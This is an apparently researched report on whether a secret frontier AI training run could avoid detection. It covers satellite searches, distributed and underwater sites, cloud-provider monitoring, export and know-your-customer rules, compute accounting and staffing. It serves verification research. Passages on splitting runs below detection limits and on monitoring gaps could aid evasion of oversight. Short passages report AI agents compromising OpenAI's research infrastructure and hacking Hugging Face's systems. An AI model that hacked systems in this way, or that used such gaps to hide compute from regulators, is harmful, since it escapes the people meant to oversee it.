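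Construction gives outsiders the most time to react. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and even Abilene's first building took almost 16 months from the first land clearing. If inspectors recognised a site when land clearing began, they would have more than a year before training could begin. But recognising it that early would be hard, because cleared land could be meant for many other kinds of building. In Epoch AI's timeline, chillers are visible at the first Abilene building in an image from 28 June 2025, and the building was fully operational around 26 September. An analyst who waited to see cooling equipment before reporting the site might have had only about three months.

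### How much open-source searches find

Epoch AI runs the most extensive public search for AI data centres. As of November 2025, it had located 15% of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, this had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

The other half of the world's AI compute may be missing from Epoch AI's data because Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites and on the United States, not because it is hidden. Epoch AI concedes that many data centres below 100 MW could be missing. It usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news story or another database, and then uses satellite images and permits to work out the details. The operator of a secret site would try to avoid leaving any of these leads, so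 46% should not be read as the chance that a similar search would find one.

There are exceptions. While examining Meta's data centre in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. In Mississippi they knew only which county to search, and found Amazon's buildings by looking for cleared land and comparing the structures with an Amazon site in Indiana. In both cases they were searching a small area for a familiar design.

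Once analysts know where a site is, comparing images with public statements is a good way to expose false ones. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a 100 MW site in Ajman planned by Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates. Images showed fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still seemed incomplete in August. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

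Khazna was exaggerating its progress, whereas a secret project would be trying to hide its own. The comparison therefore shows that images can be used to check a declaration, but it is weak evidence of how often they would reveal an undeclared site. The Federation of American Scientists itself considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Cost is one obstacle, since high-resolution images start at about $15 per square kilometre and a single set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. An intelligence agency could afford this and would probably have its own satellites, but a nonprofit would have to narrow the search first, for example with free images that are too coarse to show cooling equipment.

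### Detection at different sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how smaller sites leave fainter physical traces. The counts in the table come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed some data centres, especially in China.

| Site (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large | Detection without deliberate concealment |
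|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large and extensive | No estimate | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | Infeasible from the air or from space |

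A site with 10,000 H100e stands out because it can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. This mismatch mostly disappears at 1,000 H100e. A 100 H100e site fits inside a 12-metre container and uses air-conditioning units similar to those in 43% of American commercial buildings.

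The reference project is at the easily detected end of this scale, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't claim that a site of this size would certainly be found. They think that deliberately hiding a 100,000 H100e site would be difficult, but that even a hidden site that large can't be ruled out with full confidence. They also stress that little is known about how well concealment works.

The 10 MW boundary is based mainly on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true boundary could be well below 10 MW.

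The perfect score above 10 MW is also inconclusive, partly because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites tested. If there were 20, for example, a classifier that missed 14% of large data centres would have about a 5% chance of finding them all (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample also presumably contained data centres whose locations were already known, and few of their owners would have tried to hide them.

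Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 H100e figure rests on this single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at that scale, but it does not establish the smallest detectable site. Smaller sites might be detectable with more effort, or with methods that intelligence agencies have not made public.

### The problem of false alarms

A search also has to avoid flagging too many innocent buildings. Suppose that a classifier examines 10,000 candidate buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the others:

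9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

Even if the classifier is certain to flag the hidden site, each flagged building has only about a 1 in 101 chance of being the right one. This assumes a 1% false positive rate, since Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centres Clymer's classifier found but not how often it flagged something else.

A second source of evidence can shorten the list. If electricity records ruled out 90% of the innocent buildings, about ten would remain. This works best when the two tests wrongly flag different buildings. Both might flag a refrigerated warehouse, which has a lot of cooling equipment and draws power day and night.

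Larger sites are easier to search for, partly because there are fewer candidates. If the search could be limited to the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, a 1% false-positive rate would produce 3 to 13 false alarms. But many of the buildings the classifier correctly identified as data centres would not be hosting a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, and satellite images can't show which chips are inside. Someone would have to check in person, which requires either an agreement to allow inspections or a source inside the building.

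### Spreading the run over many sites

An operator might try to avoid detection by splitting the training run across sites too small for satellites to identify reliably. In the simplest kind of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites regularly exchange their calculated adjustments, called gradients, to keep the copies identical. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in this way. Newer methods exchange gradients less often, which requires less network capacity.

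Each of the 20 sites that Scher and Thiergart warn about would hold 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes use. They think a government that had the chips could probably hide each site. They also expect the loss of efficiency to be acceptable, and suggest that a state could easily afford a 30% increase in cost. If that 30% were all extra computation, the reference project would need 26 such sites for 90 days, or 20 sites for 117 days.

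Splitting the run would also mean more people to keep quiet. Keeping two technicians on duty around the clock at one site takes at least nine people on 40-hour weeks (2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4), so 20 sites would need about 180, compared with around 50 for one Abilene building. Construction might take less work, because small data centres can fit into existing buildings. But the network would become more of a risk, because the gradients would have to travel between sites, probably over a carrier's lines, instead of staying inside one building.

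Twenty small risks can also add up to a large one. If each site had a 5% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would be found is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

At 11% per site, the total risk reaches 90%. In practice the risks would not be independent. Sites with the same design and suppliers might all go unnoticed, but investigators who found one would know what to look for and whom to question about the rest.

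Researchers disagree about whether splitting a training run across several sites helps to keep it secret. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list decentralised training among the developments that make hidden data centres harder to find. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the research institute MIRI, concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. It assumes that the international AI agreement MIRI has proposed is in force and that several detection methods work together. Scher and Thiergart focus mainly on whether anyone could spot the buildings. Both views could be right, since a site that satellites miss may still be discovered through its chips, staff or network traffic. For the reference project, splitting up the run seems worthwhile only if the operator fears satellites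 more than informants.

### Under water

Placing the chips on the seabed would hide them from ordinary satellite cameras. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a training run with 100,000 H100e, the same size as the reference project. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable. Undersea cables already carry more electricity than the 150 to 200 MW it estimates the site would need, and seawater removes heat efficiently.

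Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the reference project would be interrupted every half hour. Not every interruption requires a repair, but technicians in an ordinary data centre often have to clean or reconnect cables by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers under water for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The failed servers stayed out of service until Microsoft raised the capsule. Natick drew only 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs, so it is weak evidence about a frontier training run. A government could install many spare chips and connections, but Teague and colleagues expect the run would still take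 much longer.

An underwater data centre would also need shipyards and cable-laying ships, which a site on land would not. Teague and colleagues estimate that the project would take 75 to 100 capsules, each drawing 2 MW, more than any independently verified underwater deployment has drawn. They assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules. About 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these can handle the power cables required. There are far fewer of these suppliers than ordinary construction firms, so a few foreign refusals could delay a government without its own shipyards or cable ships.

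Once the capsules were in place, they would be hard to find. The sea would usually disperse the heat before it produced a recognisable warm patch at the surface. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the transformers' hum, and even then listeners could mistake it for a wind farm or a pumping station. Construction would be much easier to detect, because satellites can observe the shipyards and follow the cable ships, even those that have switched off their tracking signals.

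Teague and colleagues conclude that a secret underwater site is possible but less likely than a hidden site on land, where construction attracts less attention and repairs are much easier. The greatest risk is probably an underwater site finished before anyone starts watching the ships. Even that site would need maintenance, and each visit would be another chance to detect it by satellite.

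## Running in secret on rented or declared computers

A developer that trains a secret model on computers it already uses doesn't need smugglers, builders or a new power line. Seven of the ten kinds of participant at an Abilene building either finish their work before the run begins or carry on as before, as the power company and the network carrier do. They have an innocent explanation for what they see, because the site does AI work openly every day. The developer only has to hide what some of that work is for. The people who might notice are its own staff, its auditors and, if it rents its chips, the cloud company.

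### Who owns the computers

Few companies could host the reference project. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Tencent among the largest operators. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that the five largest American owners of AI chips have an average of 2.9 million H100e each. Meta, one of those five, mostly uses its chips itself. Among American companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller CoreWeave could each plausibly rent out 100,000 H100e. It is unclear how many of them would have that much connected capacity free at any one time, and there may be a few more such companies.

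A developer that one cloud company turned away would have about four others to approach, while a buyer of smuggled chips can try dozens of resellers. Each cloud company the developer approached would also learn of the request.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside providers for computing. OpenAI has used Microsoft's computers and uses Oracle's chips at Abilene, while Anthropic works with Amazon and Google. Google, Meta and xAI have their own large clusters, so they could run the reference project without asking anyone outside the company.

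Some Chinese developers own clusters at home and also rent abroad. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish news report, reports claims that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in rented data centres in South-East Asia. It also describes a deal that gave the Shanghai start-up INF Tech access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found its Chinese customer. The *Wall Street Journal* uncovered the deal even though it was worth up to $100 million and was far smaller than the reference project.

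A cloud company can easily cut off a customer because it controls the hardware, but it may not want to. The reference run would bring in more than $400 million in rent, and the largest providers are often close partners of the developers they serve.

### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six of them to find out what information they collect. The table summarises the results.

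| Information | Examples | Do providers have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, bank account, users' locations | Yes, but customers can give false details | Who is renting |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter them | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines work together, and probably on what kind of job |
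| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | The kind of job and the amount of computing |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Not normally | Which model the customer is training, and on what |

A provider could use billing records alone to rule out almost all its customers, because very few rent enough chips for a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, nearly double the 32,000 that the reference project's assumptions imply.

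The next step is workload classification, or working out what kind of job the chips are doing. A large pretraining run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy nearly all the time, with regular patterns of data exchange between machines and little internet traffic. A model serving customers constantly exchanges data with them, so a provider with network measurements can probably tell the two apart.

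Tests of this idea have gone well under easy conditions. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but they warn that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. They also think even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using basic hardware readings such as power draw and temperature. They tested machines with at most eight chips, not frontier clusters.

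Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify than pretraining, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and large-scale use of a finished model, but it is unclear how well that judgement holds for runs that mix the two.

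Providers normally look at a customer's code and data only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when legally required, so they usually can't tell what a model is meant to do or which data went into it. Confidential computing, in which the chip shields a job from the machine's owner, could eventually let customers prove particular facts about a run without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested it for this purpose.

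The provider would probably find it harder to tell whether a training run is legal than to detect the run. A well-known AI developer that rents 100,000 chips and trains a model on them is doing what the provider expects. The provider could recognise a problem only if it knew what the developer had told the regulator.

### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that supply large amounts of computing. It also suggests that technology companies might have to keep records of their own internal use. Heim and colleagues go further, proposing that large customers declare what they are running and that the provider compare the declaration with its measurements. The provider could also withhold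 the chips until a developer proved that it had notified the government of a large run. This would let the provider block a run because it was undeclared, whereas today it can only refuse customers it already has some reason to distrust.

The United States came closest to such a scheme with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report clusters that had fast connections between machines and were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The reference run is about three times the first threshold, and its 100,000 H100e would be exactly at the second. The order lasted only until January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari note.

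In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Justia, 2024), but it never took effect. According to National Law Review, the companies and their foreign resellers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists the rule as an unfinalised proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. Even under the rule, an American developer renting from an American cloud company would not have been a foreign customer.

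Export controls seemed not to cover rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm briefing, quotes earlier advice from BIS that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It was partly meant to limit China's use of offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later.

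BIS finally restricted remote access to GPUs in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, so the reference project would have more than 130 times the threshold.

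The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, and it covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to such customers. Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone else uses the computers to train a model for one of the restricted companies.

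The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS claims that renting to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which seems to conflict with its earlier advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clear authority over rented computing. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the Senate had not when NDTV Profit published *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

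Nvidia itself will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, NDTV Profit reports. This can stop a provider from expanding, but the provider keeps the chips it already has. Nvidia was also late to refuse Megaspeed, the Singaporean company from the smuggling investigations. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

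None of these measures would expose an American developer hiding a run from American regulators, because they depend on the customer's nationality. In the EU, the AI Act places duties on companies that develop large general-purpose models, but Heim and colleagues criticised the draft Act for lacking practical ways to check compliance, such as random inspections. A separate EU directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. A site for the reference project would be far above that threshold, but these reports don't identify customers or what they run.

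### Compute accounting

Customer checks are of little use when the developer owns the computers, but compute accounting can cover this case. An inspector works out how many chip-hours a cluster could have delivered, subtracts those needed for its declared jobs, and asks about the rest.

Suppose that a firm has one million H100e, about as many as the whole Abilene campus, and secretly uses a tenth of them for the reference run. Over 90 days the fleet could deliver:

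1,000,000 × 24 × 90 = 2.16 billion chip-hours

The hidden run takes 216 million of these. With invented figures for everything else, an honest account of the remaining capacity might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 1,188 million | 55% |
| Declared training and experiments | 648 million | 30% |
| Repairs and idle time | 108 million | 5% |
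| Unexplained | 216 million | 10% |

An inspector with reliable records of which chips ran which job would be very unlikely to miss computer use on the scale of the last row, which equals 100,000 chips running continuously for three months. The inspector would also need to check that the declared jobs used as many chip-hours as the firm claimed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests repeating parts of those jobs on trusted computers.

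Without such records, the inspector has to estimate how much computing the fleet did. At full speed the fleet would perform 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so the hidden run is equivalent to only four percentage points of utilisation. Reasonable assumptions about utilisation range from the 34% that Heim and colleagues use to the 56% implied for Grok 4, and an error of six points would be larger than the entire hidden run.

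An electricity meter could show that supposedly idle chips were busy, because machines draw much more power when they are working. But power doesn't rise in proportion to the computing done. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect energy data to give only a coarse estimate that may reveal only large violations. They think inspectors looking for unauthorised training at known sites would probably need chips that log their own activity. Governments are starting to collect some simpler data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

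The same run is easier to miss in a larger fleet. If the accounts were accurate to within 5%, the reference run would stand out in any fleet smaller than two million H100e, but the five largest American owners average 2.9 million. Separate accounts for each building would make the run much easier to detect. In one Abilene building with 127,000 H100e, it would take up 79% of the capacity.

Accounts also have to be frequent to reveal a run early. A quarterly report might arrive only after the run had ended, but a monthly one would show 72 million missing chip-hours after 30 days, with two thirds of the run left.

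## How many staff a training run needs

In the company case, most of the people who could expose a secret run are the developer's own staff. Frontier developers don't usually publish how many people worked on a single run, so the best public evidence is the list of contributors at the end of a technical report.

### What contributor lists show

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer much smaller than Google, listed about 270 people under research and engineering in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and another 48 under business and compliance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published a few months later, listed about 465 in research and engineering. Large Western developers can credit more people. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000, and Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 credits more than 500.

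The number of names says little about the size of the run. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion. A common rule of thumb for estimating pretraining compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of its parameters at a time when it generates text, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens:

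6 × 16 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹² ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a seventieth of the reference project, yet the list is one of the longer ones. DeepSeek probably added names because its team grew, not because the model took more people to build.

Contributor lists overcount the people needed for one run. Someone who fixed one bug counts as much as someone who spent a year on the model. Ten of the 270 people on the V4 list had already left the team. The V4 report also covers more than one model and includes work on web search and Chinese writing that a secret run could do without. Much of the effort behind a report goes into inventing new methods, and a project that copied known ones could skip some of it.

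The lists also leave people out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists data annotators under a separate heading. The V4 list has no such heading, though people presumably still labelled data for it. DeepSeek also thanks testers without naming most of them, and it trained V4.1-Flash partly on records of how outside partners had used its models. Technicians who replace broken parts in the data centre rarely appear on such lists.

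DeepSeek doesn't separate its researchers by function, but *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does so for a project at StepFun, another Chinese developer. It lists 25 people in research and data, 19 in evaluation, 17 in infrastructure and 6 sponsors. The project built an agent for online research, and the list has no pre-training group. If 61 people, not counting sponsors, worked on just the later stages of one fairly narrow system, a team of that size would be small for an entire frontier model.

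### Who would know what

The table shows what each group does and what it would learn about a secret run if the developer told people only what their work requires.

| Group | Work | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and planning | Sets goals, allots chips and money | Everything |
| Pre-training | Designs the model, chooses the settings, watches the run | The full scale, at least for the leads |
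| Infrastructure | Keeps the chips working together, restarts failed jobs | The number of chips, for those who launch or restart the job |
| Data | Collects, filters and mixes the training data | The total amount, for the few who assemble the final mix |
| Post-training | Fine-tunes the model and runs reinforcement learning | The model's approximate size and abilities |
| Evaluation | Tests the model | How capable it is |
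| Security, finance and legal | Controls access, pays bills, handles contracts | The cost, or the names of those involved |

Some staff have to know the full scale of the run. Pre-training leads need to know the model's size and the amount of training data to choose sensible settings, and anyone who knows both numbers can do the calculation above. The job fails frequently, and the engineers who restart it can see how many chips it uses, although software can handle many restarts.

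A larger group could work out that something was going on. An accountant who saw 216 million chip-hours without a project name would have good reason to ask what they were for. Post-training and evaluation staff might learn nothing about the pre-training run, but they would notice that the model was better than any the company had announced. Other researchers might also notice that they had fewer chips, because a secret run would take chips they had planned to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how strong the demand for chips is inside a developer. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week, and extra use by other models offset about 85% of the decline.

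The remaining staff don't need to know anything about the run. Someone who removes duplicate web pages, writes software for faster arithmetic, or grades answers to chemistry questions does the same work whether the next run is small or enormous. Several of them could leave the company and have nothing useful to tell a regulator.

### What compartmentalisation costs

A developer could limit how many people know what its systems can do by dividing the work more strictly. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay on the AI Futures blog, predicts that when a developer builds AI that matches the best human experts at every cognitive task, only leadership, security staff and a few teams inside a silo will know what the latest systems can do. Non-disclosure terms would help keep those people quiet, but they wouldn't make the divided work easier.

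The work is hard to divide because its parts depend on one another. OpenAI describes AI research as a series of steps that include designing an improvement, testing it at scale, catching bugs and adding the change to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. If a run starts to go wrong, the cause could be a bad batch of data, a faulty chip or a poor setting. The people responsible for each can look at the same logs within minutes if the team is open, but in a divided team somebody with wider access has to pass questions between them, and that person may not be available at night.

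OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of how much such barriers slow work. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted. The measures were meant to contain AI agents, and OpenAI had also deliberately paused some training, so secrecy alone would cause a smaller decline. Still, the episode suggests that a team moved into a closed environment can need weeks to adjust, which would be a serious delay for a 90-day run.

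Compartmentalisation also makes errors harder to find. Suppose that a run has a flaw and that each person who can see the relevant results has a 2% chance of spotting it. The chance that everyone misses it is:

- 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2% if 200 people can see the results
- 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% if only 40 can

The real difference is probably smaller, since the 40 would include the experts most likely to notice. But some errors are found only because many people use a model for ordinary work. DeepSeek collects failures that its own employees report "at scale" and turns them into training tasks. For an internal coding test, it gathered about 200 tasks from more than 50 engineers. A secret project would lack most of this help.

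Safety checks could suffer most. The AI Futures essay predicts that only a few dozen people would check whether a secret system was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its developers intended. It estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, and the essay is arguing against secrecy, but it seems right that openness would bring more. A developer might not mind losing outside critics as much as finding that its model was unusable after $400 million worth of computing.

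### How AI agents change the count

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, now do part of the work of training new models. Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%.

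About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Even so, Anthropic says Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

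The companies produced all these figures themselves. Anthropic based its index on internal records such as Slack messages. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and calls its measurements preliminary. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI met its goal of an "automated research intern" by its own metrics. Both companies have reasons to impress investors, and by September they were also calling for a slower pace, which gave them a reason to stress how fast AI was advancing.

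Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. He warns that others at METR disagree, and that only Claude has checked his maths.

These figures give very different answers for a team that would need 200 people without agents:

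| Assumption | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| The 26% of work that AI leads needs no staff, and nothing else changes | 148 |
| Each person's output doubles | 100 |
| Each agent-workday replaces a human workday (200 ÷ 4.1) | 49 |

eWeek warns against the reading in the last row. The first row is also unrealistic, because people supervise the work that AI leads, but it leaves out the time saved on the much larger share of work where AI only collaborates. A figure near 100 seems the most plausible of the three. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. At that ratio, two people could replace the team of 200, but no developer has shown anything close to this.

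So far, developers seem to use agents to do more work with the same staff or a larger one. DeepSeek's list grew by 72% even as its agents became able to build training tasks. For coding tasks, one agent checks whether a software project can run in isolation and designs the task, and a second sets up the environment. Other agents then attempt the task, another inspects the results, and a repair agent fixes mistakes. A secret project would have a stronger reason than DeepSeek to use agents to reduce its staff.

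The first staff that automation replaces will probably be those who know least about the project. At OpenAI, agents have taken over much of the work of troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. High-level planning is still a very small share of what the agents write. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Review is also slow to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. People will also still be needed to repair hardware, because that work is manual.

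Apart from the repair technicians, the people who stay longest are mostly those who see the full scale of the run. Halving the staff would therefore reduce the witting group by much less than half. The witting share of the staff might also rise, because one person who directs agents across data, training and evaluation sees work that three teams used to do.

Agents can't complain to a friend or resign in protest, but they can expose a secret project in other ways. They leave detailed logs, and people review the most serious cases. Anthropic's monitoring system sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Agents can also attract outside attention. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If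 a secret project's agents did the same, the victim would have a reason to investigate.

A project that rented agents from another developer would also show that developer its code. It could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers. A coding test by DeepSeek suggests that the loss of quality would be tolerable. DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro passed 20 of 30 tasks drawn from the work of DeepSeek's engineers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 21. However, DeepSeek ran the test itself, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

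### An estimate for the reference project

The table gives three staffing estimates for a run with 100,000 H100e in the company case. They cover final preparations, the 90-day run, post-training and testing, but not the years of earlier research. The estimates are judgements based on the lists above, and the split between functions is less certain than the totals.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
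| Leadership and planning | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Pre-training | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Infrastructure | 15 | 50 | 120 |
| Data | 8 | 30 | 80 |
| Post-training | 8 | 40 | 100 |
| Evaluation | 4 | 25 | 60 |
| Security, finance and legal | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 200 | 500 |
| See the full scale | 40 | 65 | 125 |
| Could infer it | 12 | 90 | 225 |
| Need to know nothing | 3 | 45 | 150 |

The low estimate assumes an experienced team that reuses a method, gives most of the coding to agents and accepts a less polished model. The infrastructure team can't shrink much further. Keeping two engineers on shift around the clock takes about nine people, as it does for technicians, and others have to prepare the software and fix faults that the night shift can't. A team of 55 would also be smaller than the StepFun group, whose listed work didn't include pre-training, so this estimate depends heavily on agents.

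The middle estimate starts from the 270 researchers and engineers behind V4, subtracts those who worked on products or had left, and adds a few support staff. DeepSeek's team already used agents every day, so the figure includes some of the savings from automation. The high estimate is close to the V4.1-Flash list plus a business team like V4's. It fits a developer that is inventing new methods in secret or that can't move people off other work without having to explain why. Google's list of 3,000 names is a poor guide to all three estimates, because it almost certainly includes many people the run wouldn't need.

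The number of witting participants varies much less than the total number of staff. The high estimate has about nine times as many staff as the low one, but only three times as many who see the project's full scale. In a team of 55, almost everyone has to work across several functions, so little can be hidden from them. The low estimate has 145 fewer people than the middle one, but the witting group shrinks by only 25. The number who could infer the project's scale falls more, from 90 to 12.

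These totals leave out the roughly 50 people who would operate the building. In the company case, they already work there and don't need to know about the run. A buyer of diverted chips would probably need more infrastructure engineers, because its hardware might be a mix of models from several sellers. A government that spread the run over 20 sites would need about 180 technicians, nearly as many as the entire technical team in the middle estimate, and more engineers to keep the sites working together.

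## How companies keep secrets, and who can make them disclose

A developer that ran the reference project on its own computers would depend on about 200 staff keeping quiet, roughly 65 of whom would know the project's full scale. It can discourage leaks with contracts, money and limits on who knows what. But directors, investors, auditors and officials are entitled to ask some questions about its work.

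### Contracts, equity and dismissal

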